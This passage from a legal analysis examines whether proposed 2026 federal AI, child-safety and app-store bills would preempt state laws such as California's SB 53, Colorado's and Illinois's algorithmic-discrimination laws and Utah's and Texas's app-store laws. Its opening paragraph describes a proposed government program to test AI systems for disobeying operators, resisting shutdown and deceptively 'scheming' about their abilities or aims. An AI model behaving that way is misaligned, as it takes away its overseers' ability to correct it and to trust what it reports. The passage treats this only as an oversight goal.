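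The program's purpose was similar to that of the state laws. Government testers would have looked for loss-of-control scenarios, in which a system disobeys its operators or resists shutdown, and for "scheming behavior", in which it deceives them about its abilities or aims. They would also have assessed the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists could turn a system into a weapon. Title VI would also have required the department to develop options for handling artificial superintelligence, including potential nationalization.

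Title VI had no preemption clause, so a company that wanted to avoid complying with SB 53 would have had to persuade a court that preemption was implied. It might have argued that the two laws conflict, because the federal program offers classified tests while California makes companies publish summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 largely avoids that conflict by letting developers redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law.

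Title VI does not require a system to pass the Energy Department's tests. A developer may release a system once it has joined the program and given the department what it requested, whatever the tests reveal. California would therefore not have been contradicting any federal finding that the system was safe. This would have weakened another argument a company might have made, that a state could not second-guess a system the department had tested.

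Field preemption is the company's best argument. States are already barred from regulating nuclear safety on that ground, and Title VI would have assigned frontier testing to the Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear arsenal. But the rest of the title weakens the argument. It would have expired after seven years and required the department to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days, so Congress would plainly have regarded the field as unfinished. Blackburn also included express clauses on state law elsewhere in the draft, so a court would have had reason to treat their omission from Title VI as deliberate.

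Another part of the draft, Title VII, seems to have been written on the assumption that other safety laws would continue. It would have let people sue developers in federal court over harm from AI systems. A system that violated an applicable product safety statute or regulation would have counted as defective with respect to the risks that the statute or regulation was meant to reduce, and the text does not limit this to federal statutes. A breach of California's SB 53 could therefore have helped a plaintiff win a federal case if the court accepted SB 53 as a product safety statute. That is uncertain because most of SB 53's duties fall on the company, not the product. Title VII itself would have overridden state law only where the two conflicted.

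Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft largely permitted state regulation. The law firm attributed this in large part to the clause protecting generally applicable law. That clause would not have protected SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which single out a small class of AI companies, but both would have survived because nothing in the draft displaced them.

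If the June bill had contained Title VI and preempted state law on every subject it covered, it would have preempted state law on testing advanced AI for catastrophic risk. SB 53's survival could therefore have depended on whether the negotiators kept the testing program under "communities", one of the four areas in Blackburn's June speech.

The White House probably would not have accepted the program. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found the draft in "significant tension" with the March framework. The foundation objected that Title VI duplicated the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. It also argued that collecting model weights from every leading company would give foreign hackers a valuable new target,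 and noted that intruders had breached an Energy Department nuclear weapons facility in July 2025.

The security objection is strong, but it concerns where and how the government should test models, and supporters could have met it by testing on the companies' own premises. Politically, the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI later in June weaken that evidence, since they show the administration was willing to hold back releases when alarmed. But restricting releases case by case at its own discretion is different from accepting a permanent testing program in law.

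### The House draft

The Blackburn package could have affected state frontier laws only indirectly, but the House draft addressed the subject explicitly. Representatives Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June with two more sponsors from each party.

The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes federal duties that closely follow California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also uses California's figures of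 50 people and $1 billion.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per day |
| Status in June 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Discussion draft |

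The House draft went further than California's SB 53 on audits. Each large developer would have to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. The auditors would check whether the company followed its own framework and whether that framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Tech Policy Press reported that the audits would happen twice a year. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to hire any, and largely leaves the adequacy of the framework to the company.

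The draft would have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This would have encouraged organizations to become auditors, but removed one reason for them to be careful. CAISI could have revoked the license of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods, so audit quality would have depended heavily on how closely CAISI supervised the auditors. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

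In exchange, section 121 would have preempted any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to the draft text Roll Call quoted. States would have kept their laws on the use and deployment of AI, their generally applicable laws, and common-law remedies such as injury suits. DLA Piper concluded that state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected.

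Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier-model laws would be "federalized". It said AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would be "preempted", along with the part of California's SB 942 on watermarking AI content. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction. The choice of words probably reflects what Congress offered as a replacement. The frontier-model laws had close federal counterparts, whereas the nearest provision to AB 2013 in Trahan's summary is a pilot program to design a template for documenting models.

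The text may not have achieved everything Trahan's office intended. SB 53 regulates deployment as well as development. Its transparency report is due when a company releases a model, and many of the incidents it covers would happen after release. California could have tried to keep that part of its law by arguing that those duties fell within the exception for deployment. DLA Piper, more cautious than Trahan's office, wrote only that the draft "could" preempt the three frontier laws. A sponsor's explanatory document might have persuaded some judges, but it would not have been part of the statute.

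States would have kept a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could have sought injunctions under the federal law and asked to receive incident reports, audits and referrals from the auditors. Trahan's summary does not say that they could have collected the daily fines.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His point holds for New York's 72-hour deadline, which a slower federal deadline would have replaced in most cases. It holds even more for future state laws, because no state could have responded to a new danger by regulating development more strictly while the preemption lasted. But the federal audits and daily fines would have been stronger than what California already had.

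Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The House draft arguably passed that test on frontier safety, or at least came close, but it did not pass on training data.

Preemption would have ended three years after enactment. Trahan's summary applies the three-year limit only to the preemption section, so the federal duties would apparently have continued. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could then have taken effect again alongside the federal rules, unless Congress had extended the preemption or the states had repealed their laws. Companies would have had a strong reason to press for an extension.

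### The state frontier laws under each scope

If the package had preempted only state laws that conflict with federal law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have survived almost intact. The measures named in June do not address catastrophic risk, and even under the Energy Department program, companies could have obeyed both federal and state law. Disputes would most likely have been over details, such as whether a company could publish a finding from a classified test. The Illinois measure would also have survived, unless it required something that federal law forbade.

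If preemption had been limited by subject matter, the laws would probably have survived, but that depends on what was in the bill, which nobody outside the talks had seen. They were safe if the package consisted of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. They would have been in serious doubt if Blackburn had carried over the evaluation program from March, and the December clause would have overridden them outright. Under the evaluation program, test reports would have gone to the companies and recommendations to Congress, but developers would not have had to publish anything. If the program had replaced the state laws, the government would have learned more about the models, but the public would have lost the safety frameworks that California already required developers to publish. Later federal bills on frontier models raised the same problem of what to give the states in return for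 preemption.

Broad preemption would have overridden all three states' laws, assuming the Illinois measure resembled the other two. The laws apply only to AI companies, so the usual exception for generally applicable law would not have covered them. They also regulate AI development, which the March framework would have barred states from doing. Judging by the June list of federal measures, Congress would not have replaced them. States could still have sued a developer for deceiving consumers about a model's safety or for injuries it caused, but they could not have required a safety framework or an incident report.

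## Algorithmic discrimination laws in Colorado and Illinois

Employers, landlords, banks and insurers use software to score or rank applicants. This software can disadvantage women, older people or a racial minority even if nobody intends it and the software receives no data on sex, age or race. For example, a hiring model trained on records of a company's past employees may learn to favor applicants who resemble them. Lawyers say a test has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but screens out one group more than others.

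Colorado and Illinois both passed laws on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Colorado created separate duties for companies that make or use AI, while Illinois added a short passage on AI to its general civil-rights statute. None of the three measures that Blackburn's office named in June covers hiring, housing or lending. But "censorship and bias" in AI training was one of the four areas she said she would bar states from regulating, and a company could have argued that laws against biased software fall into that area.

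### Colorado's 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. These were decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

Developers of these systems and the companies that deployed them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) explained that the term covered unlawful differential "treatment or impact", so a company could breach its duty without meaning to discriminate.

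Deployers had to do most of the work. They had to adopt a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a modification, according to HR Dive (2024). They also had to notify people before using a system to make a decision about them, and explain how the system had contributed to an unfavorable decision. Developers had to give deployers documentation on training data and known risks of discrimination, and publish an inventory of their high-risk systems. If a developer discovered a new risk of discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

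Colorado Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser expressed reservations about the act and warned of a "state-by-state patchwork", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and instead postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

### The xAI lawsuit and the halt to enforcement

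Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). On that view, a state interferes with a developer's speech when it makes the developer adjust a model to avoid unequal results.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, arguing instead that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that companies had to prevent unintentional disparate impact. In its court filing, it argued that this would force developers themselves to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The department also objected to the act's exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or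 "redress historic discrimination".

The exemption was easier to challenge because it let companies favor some groups on purpose. Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so a court that fully accepted the department's argument against disparate-impact rules would cast doubt on that law as well.

No court has decided the case. On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the judge to pause the case because Colorado's legislature was expected to replace the act. According to the motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he finished writing rules. A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026).

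The order is a weak precedent because the state had agreed to the pause. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the order rested on the likelihood of a new law, not on the merits of the constitutional claims.

### The replacement law

Senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May; the Senate passed it 34–1, the House passed it 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

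It removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, and mainly leaves people with rights to information. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The signed text still requires notice before a decision, contrary to what Lowenstein Sandler told its clients, but a company can comply by posting a prominent public notice.

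Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. Arnold & Porter put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

The new law relies on older statutes to address discrimination itself. Section 6-1-1707 confirms that people can sue developers and deployers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws over decisions that the technology influenced. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

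### Which Colorado law existed in June 2026

The signed text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 act, but the repeal and most of the bill's other provisions take effect only on 1 January 2027. A few provisions, chiefly those requiring the attorney general to write rules, took effect on signing, and the 14 May effective date on the legislature's website applies only to them. Law firms generally told clients that the 2024 act was finished, and Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that it "will not take effect", which was right in practice.

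The 2024 act therefore remained on the statute book throughout June, and its duties formally began on June 30. Nobody could enforce them, because a federal court had blocked the state, Weiser had promised to hold off, and the act gave no one else the right to sue. Its successor had become law, but companies did not yet have to follow it. A federal statute passed that summer would have preempted both Colorado laws at a time when neither had practical force.

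### Illinois's HB 3773

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's simpler law, HB 3773, in August 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so in June it was the only one of these laws that companies had to obey. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, which has prohibited discrimination in employment, housing and credit since 1980, but the amendment covers only employment.

HB 3773 makes it a civil-rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees based on a protected characteristic. The ban applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment. Employers must notify employees when they use AI for any of these purposes, and they may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

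The Illinois amendment does not require risk-management programs, impact assessments or documentation from developers. But individuals can enforce it more easily than Colorado's laws, because a worker can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights and may later be able to go to court.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 replacement | Illinois's HB 3773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, credit, insurance and other major services | Much the same, without legal services | Employment only |
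| Rule on discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Existing civil-rights law applies | Ban on AI with a discriminatory effect |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general; individuals can sue under older laws | State agency and individuals |
| Status in June 2026 | On the books but blocked | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | In force |

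### The Workday case and older civil-rights law

Older laws already cover much of the same conduct, as a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and received only rejections, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

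Mobley's claims rest mainly on the federal statutes against discrimination by race, age and disability, which date from 1964, 1967 and 1990, and none relies on an AI law. Those statutes bind employers, and Workday was not the employer. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

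No version of the June package would have affected federal claims like these, because a clause that preempts state law does not apply to federal statutes. Similar claims under the general provisions of a state civil-rights act would also have been fairly safe, since both Blackburn's March draft and the White House's framework left generally applicable law in place.

The newer laws in Colorado and Illinois add notice rules meant to tell people when an algorithm is in use. Mobley had to infer from the speed and number of his rejections that software was behind them, and an applicant who receives one rejection after a week has little reason to suspect it. State law has also mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which left such claims largely to private plaintiffs and the states.

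### Political bias and discrimination as one subject

Blackburn's March draft is the best guide to what "censorship and bias" might have meant in a bill. Providers of high-risk AI systems would have needed an annual independent audit for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). Larger AI companies and federal agencies would also have had to give their staff annual ethics training. MeriTalk reported that Blackburn justified the audits by what she called a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".

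A company that wanted to escape Colorado's law could have reasonably argued that the federal audits covered the same subject. The draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office put the audits under the heading "Bias mitigation and equity", which is broad enough to cover race and sex. Like the draft, Colorado's 2024 act used the term "high-risk" for the systems it regulated. If Congress had given the term a similar meaning, the federal auditor and the state would have examined the same hiring software for unfair treatment of applicants.

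In April a senior Justice Department official accused laws like Colorado's of promoting "ideological bias". On 1 July the FTC proposed the policy statement required by Trump's December order and described Colorado's act as an attempt to make companies alter their models' output to advance the state's "ideological objectives". Senator Marsha Blackburn's office had already circulated *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, in which Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, credited her bill with carrying out Trump's plan to stop "algorithmic discrimination" mandates.

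These remarks give reasons for disliking Colorado's approach, but they are weak evidence of what a federal statute would have covered. Davis was endorsing a draft with no clause against such mandates. The FTC's statement came after June and relied on the commission's existing power over deceptive practices, which suggests that the administration hoped to defeat Colorado's law without waiting for Congress.

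There are stronger reasons to treat political bias and algorithmic discrimination as separate subjects. Federal employment law has covered race and sex since 1964 but has never treated political affiliation the same way. An audit showing that a model ranked Republicans and Democrats equally would not have shown how it ranked women. Blackburn also spoke of bias in AI training, whereas Illinois regulates how employers use finished products, and Colorado's replacement law mostly regulates what companies tell people about decisions. The federal audits would not have replaced the rights in these state laws, and a court would probably have hesitated to find that Congress had removed a job applicant's right to human review by requiring audits for political bias.

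Whether the preemption clause overrode these state laws would have depended mainly on its wording. A clause limited to "political bias" or "viewpoint discrimination" would not have overridden them. If the clause had covered "bias in AI systems", Colorado's 2024 act would have been hard to defend, because its whole purpose was to prevent bias. Its replacement would have been easier to defend because it dropped the duty to prevent bias.

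### Whether the Illinois law is generally applicable

Illinois would also have had a defense under the exception for generally applicable law. The Human Rights Act is clearly such a law, since it applies whether the discrimination comes from a manager's prejudice, a written test or a computer program. But the passage HB 3773 added to the act applies specifically to AI, which would have complicated the defense.

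Courts usually judge preemption one provision at a time, so they would have looked at what each part of HB 3773 does. Its place in the Illinois Human Rights Act would not have decided the question, because any state could then protect an AI law by inserting it into an older code, and the exception would defeat the rule. Colorado, for example, put its AI rules inside the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which is just as general.

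The ban on AI with a discriminatory effect has the strongest case for counting as a general law, because civil-rights law already applies the same principle to other ways of choosing employees. The March draft's exception included general laws that address AI, and it also seems to have allowed for laws of this kind. Connecticut's 2026 statute is similar. According to Arnold & Porter, it amends the state's anti-discrimination law so that an employer cannot defend itself by pointing out that an automated system made the decision.

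The notice rule is much harder to defend as general. An employer who reads résumés by hand owes applicants no such notice, so the duty applies only because the employer uses AI. The rule also resembles the burdens on lawful uses of AI that the White House's March framework opposed, because screening résumés is lawful and the rule makes it slightly harder to do with software.

Illinois's ZIP code rule may or may not count as an AI rule. It appears in the passage on AI, but it can be read to forbid employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy with or without AI, which would make it a general rule.

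### The discrimination laws under each scope

Preemption limited to conflicting state laws would have left both states' laws in force. A company can have its software audited for political bias and also tell applicants that it uses the software. Colorado's replacement law excuses a company from any disclosure that federal law prohibits, and it lets lenders use their federal credit notices to satisfy the state's rules if the notices contain enough information. The most plausible conflict would have been over section 6-1-1707. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC objected that this section exposes AI companies to liability for discrimination by their customers. But Mobley is suing Workday on a similar theory under federal law, so a court would have had trouble finding that federal policy forbids such liability.

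The Colorado and Illinois laws would also have survived if the package had consisted of only the three named measures, because those measures would not have covered their subject matter. If the package had included Blackburn's fourth area, Illinois's law would probably still have survived, because it concerns employment decisions and is arguably a general law, at least in part. Colorado's replacement law would probably have survived too, though this is less certain. Colorado's 2024 act would have been in real doubt, but losing it would not have affected companies, because no one could penalize them for violating it.

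Broad preemption would have overridden most of what Colorado had enacted. The state could have argued that its replacement law is not aimed at AI, because it covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to inform a decision, including simple scoring formulas. That argument would have had limited success, because the law treats decisions made with computers differently from those made without them, and Blackburn's March draft borrowed a 2020 federal definition of AI wide enough to include most hiring software. Under a narrower definition of AI, an employer using a basic points formula would, oddly, have had to offer human review, while one using a neural network would not.

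Broad preemption would probably have ended Illinois's notice rule and might also have ended its ban on discriminatory AI. Employers would have gained little from the ban's removal, because the rest of the Illinois Human Rights Act would still have prohibited discrimination in hiring. Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act would also have remained in force. Rejected applicants in both states could still have sued, but they would have been less likely to know that software had ranked them.

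xAI's pending suit also threatened Colorado's law, regardless of what Congress did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the replacement law. The Justice Department's equal-protection claim does not fit the new law well because legislators removed both the duty to prevent disparate impact and the exemption for diversity. xAI's speech claim is also weaker because the new law no longer requires developers to guard against discriminatory results when they design a model.

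## State laws on social media, age checks and app stores

State laws on children's use of social media and app stores rarely mention artificial intelligence. They require companies to check users' ages, get a parent's permission or turn off certain features for minors. The June package still put these laws at greater risk than most AI laws, because Blackburn's office had described preemption in terms of subject matter, and two of the three measures it named, KOSA and age verification, cover the same subject as these state laws.

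The package covered age checks in app stores, so Utah and Texas could not have argued, as Colorado could, that it left the subject of their laws alone. Their laws would have survived only if the package let states go further than Congress, and the bills Blackburn wanted to combine conflicted on whether to allow that.

### The floor in the Kids Online Safety Act

Section 301 of the U.S. Senate (2025) text of KOSA preempts a state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with the act. Under the same section, nothing in the act prohibits a state from enacting a law that "provides greater protection to minors", so the act sets a minimum level of protection that states may exceed.

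The second sentence rules out the argument that KOSA's duties are the most that states may require. A platform could still have argued that a particular state law does not protect minors any better than KOSA does. That argument would have some basis if the law required teenagers to hand over identity documents, which could be stolen. But even a state law that gave minors no extra protection would have survived unless it conflicted with KOSA.

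Age checks would probably have caused the most disputes. Under section 112, nothing in KOSA requires a platform to verify ages or to collect age data that it does not already collect. This wording limits only what KOSA itself requires and does not stop states from requiring age checks, though a platform might have argued that it did. Some companies might check ages even though KOSA does not require it, to be sure of complying with the federal rules on minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

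Section 441 of Blackburn's March draft repeats the clause that lets states go further than Congress. Duball, in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, quoted the privacy consultant Ariel Fox Johnson, who had not expected the clause. She suggested that lawmakers may have understood how difficult a federal ceiling would be when the states had passed so many children's laws and Congress so few.

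Blackburn had copied the clause almost word for word from the 2025 bill. It was still surprising, because she was promoting the draft as a single national rulebook for AI.

She did change one word, replacing "Act" with "title", so that both sentences applied only to the part of the draft that contained KOSA. That change could have mattered in June, because the package was to combine KOSA with age verification for app stores, and the App Store Accountability Act has a very different preemption clause. If the negotiators had kept "title", KOSA's protection for stricter state laws would not have extended to the app-store provisions.

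### The ceiling in the App Store Accountability Act

The U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced, would apply to app stores with more than five million users in the United States. When someone opened an account, the store would have to verify the person's age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). It would have to link a minor's account to a parent's and obtain the parent's consent before the minor downloaded or bought an app or made an in-app purchase.

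The store would also pass the user's age group to app developers. Developers would have to rely on that information and could not enforce their terms of service against a minor unless the store had confirmed that a parent consented.

Section 9 bars states from keeping or enforcing any law "related to the provisions of this Act", except contract and tort law. States therefore could not set stricter rules on the subjects the act covers. State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, but not if the FTC was already suing the same company over the same violation.

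Because courts have tended to read "related to" broadly, section 9 might also have preempted state laws on social media. As the developer of the Instagram app, Meta would have had to use the app store's age signal and check for parental consent. A state law that makes Meta verify ages itself, or obtain a parent's consent for each account, arguably relates to those provisions even if it never mentions app stores.

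States could have replied that Lee's bill lets developers use the age data to comply with "applicable laws and regulations". That wording suggests he expected other laws on age to remain in force, though he may have meant only federal ones. States could also have argued that people can use social media through a web browser, without downloading anything from an app store. A court could have ruled for either side, and platforms would have had good reason to sue.

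Section 10 would have created another risk for the states by keeping the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part. Companies were already challenging state age checks under the First Amendment. A successful challenge to the federal age checks could have removed the federal rule while leaving the ban on state laws in place. States would have argued that their laws cannot be "related to" a provision that is no longer in effect.

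### The Utah and Texas app-store laws

Utah passed the first app-store law in March 2025. Texas, Louisiana and Alabama followed, and California passed a modified version, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Utah First State to Amend its App Store Accountability Act*.

Utah's law closely resembles Lee's bill and uses the same four age groups. Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), an app store must verify the age group of each account holder, link a minor's account to a parent's, and obtain consent before a download or purchase. The amendments added duties for apps preinstalled on a phone. They also let a developer ask the store to keep minors from downloading its app.

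Legislators strengthened the law in some respects, as Deseret News (2026) reported, but they also delayed its main duties until 6 May 2027, ended a state agency's power to write rules on age verification, and left enforcement to families. A minor or parent harmed by certain violations can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Those violations include enforcing terms of service without a parent's consent and misusing age data, but not merely failing to check a user's age.

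The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include app stores, sued in February 2026 to block Utah's law. It dropped the case on 21 April because of the amendments, according to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*. The law firm warned that companies might now have to wait for a family to sue before challenging the law again. As of June, no court had blocked the law, but companies did not yet have to comply with it.

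The Texas law, Senate Bill 2420, was further along. It requires much the same age checks and parental consent, and it makes developers rate their apps by age, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. A federal judge blocked it on 23 December 2025, about a week before it was due to take effect. CCIA's *Appeals Court Pauses Injunction on Texas' App Store Law* (2026) reported that an appeals court temporarily lifted the block on 28 May.

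A week later, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law during the appeal (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Ken Paxton*, 2026). The judges thought the law regulates commercial speech at most, because a person who downloads an app accepts terms of service and often gives personal data in exchange. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech. The judges also thought the lower court had gone too far by barring Texas from enforcing the law against anyone, including companies that had not sued.

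The order was preliminary because the judges decided only that Texas would probably win. CCIA (2026) asked the Supreme Court in June to restore the block. The Court declined in early July, according to *Startup News Digest 07/10/26* (2026), the newsletter of Engine, a startup advocacy group that had supported CCIA's request.

Section 9 of Lee's bill would have preempted both the Texas and Utah laws, because they regulate the same age checks and parental consent as the bill. Most families would have noticed little difference at the app store, but they would have lost what each state had added to the common model. Texas families would have lost the required age ratings, since Lee's bill requires only that any rating a developer chooses to give be plain and concise. Utah families would have lost the rules on preinstalled apps and the right to sue for $1,000 per violation.

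A Utah parent suing under the preempted statute might have argued that the suit was a tort claim covered by the carve-out. That argument would probably have failed, because the company's duty came from the statute itself. An ordinary negligence claim would have been more likely to survive preemption.

Lee's bill, including section 9, would have taken effect a year after enactment. Texas could have kept enforcing its law until then. Utah's duties might have applied for only a few months before federal law displaced them.

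### Parental consent and personalized feeds

Other states regulate social media platforms directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a minor a feed that selects posts using data about that user, or send the minor overnight notifications about such a feed. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes rules on matters such as how to determine users' ages. Engine reported in July that New York was still working on regulations for its online safety laws, so platforms probably did not yet have to comply in June.

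KOSA deals with the same feeds in two ways. Title II would make platforms let every user switch to a feed that ignores personal data, except what the user has deliberately supplied, such as search terms or accounts to follow. Platforms would also have to start children on the strictest available settings, as Mitchell noted. A teenager could change those settings, whereas New York gives that decision to a parent.

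New York's law would have survived under section 301, because a platform could obey both the state and federal laws by keeping the personalized feed off until a parent agreed.

The White House list of 8 June, as Mitchell's sources recalled it, would have had the opposite result. Its narrow part, on conflicting state laws, matches KOSA's clause and preempts less than section 9 of Lee's bill. But its broad part covered all state social media protections, including parental consent.

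New York's law is a social media protection, and its main requirement is parental consent. Under the White House list, a 15-year-old in New York could have turned the personalized feed back on without asking a parent. KOSA would not have required the platform to verify the user's age.

The list also departed from the administration's earlier position. According to Duball, Trump's December order had indicated that the coming recommendation to Congress would not propose preempting state laws on children's online safety. Steptoe read the March framework as preserving such laws, but Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, described the framework in April as a ceiling on child-safety protections and Blackburn's draft as a floor. Neither the order nor the framework bound the White House in June, but state legislators who had relied on them would have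 had reason to feel misled.

States would also have lost the power to pass new laws. In April the Massachusetts House passed a bill that would make platforms verify users' ages, ban children under 14, and obtain a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. The state Senate preferred to ban features such as infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations for minors, and Engine reported in July that the two proposals were still competing.

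With KOSA's floor in place, Massachusetts could probably have enacted either one. The ban on children under 14 would not contradict KOSA, which gives no child a right to an account, though a platform might have objected that KOSA's rules for users under 13 imply that some platforms will have such users. Under the White House list, Massachusetts would have had to abandon both proposals.

### The House's KIDS Act

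On 29 June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, H.R. 7757, which combines a version of KOSA with other bills on children's privacy and safety. The House and Senate disagreed over whether KOSA should include a duty of care, but their versions have similar preemption clauses.

The KIDS Act would set a "federal floor", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). It would preempt state laws only where they conflict with it and leave in force those that give minors greater protection. It also expressly preserves contract, tort and product-liability law, which section 301 of the Senate's KOSA does not mention.

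The research service said a state law that prohibited gaming platforms from limiting users' spending would probably be preempted, because the federal act requires platforms to offer such limits for minors. It said a state law that gave parents more control over minors' activities than the act requires "may be enforceable". New York's consent rule is a law of this second kind. Although "may" is cautious, the act's wording strongly favors such laws.

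The House clause probably narrowed during the spring. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill 28 to 24 in March, with every Democrat opposed. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that Democrats had objected to its preemption language. The Congressional Record's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* shows that House leaders brought an amended bill to the floor under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach that threshold, which gave them a reason to let states go further.

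Thirteen months after voting for the ten-year moratorium, the House agreed that states could protect children online more strictly than Congress did. The terms Blackburn's office had described three weeks earlier looked harsh toward the states by comparison, because they would have preempted all state law on the subject.

The two versions of KOSA also cover different services. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Senate bill includes video games, messaging apps and video streaming services, some of which might fall outside the House bill. Wider coverage protects more children. If the federal law is a floor, it doesn't remove more state laws, but if preemption follows the subject of the federal law, the stronger Senate bill would have overridden more of them.

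### The social media and app-store laws under each scope

| State measure | Conflict scope | Subject-matter scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah and Texas app-store laws | Survive | Preempted | Probably survive, unless section 9 of Lee's bill also applies |
| New York's law on personalized feeds | Survives | Preempted | In doubt |
| Massachusetts House bill, if enacted | Survives | Preempted | Probably survives, unless section 9 also applies |

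Limiting preemption to state laws that conflict with federal law would have saved the Utah and Texas laws only if the negotiators had replaced section 9 with a narrower clause. Few real conflicts would then have remained. For example, Lee's bill counts a married 17-year-old as a minor and Utah's law does not, but an app store could satisfy both by asking for a parent's consent.

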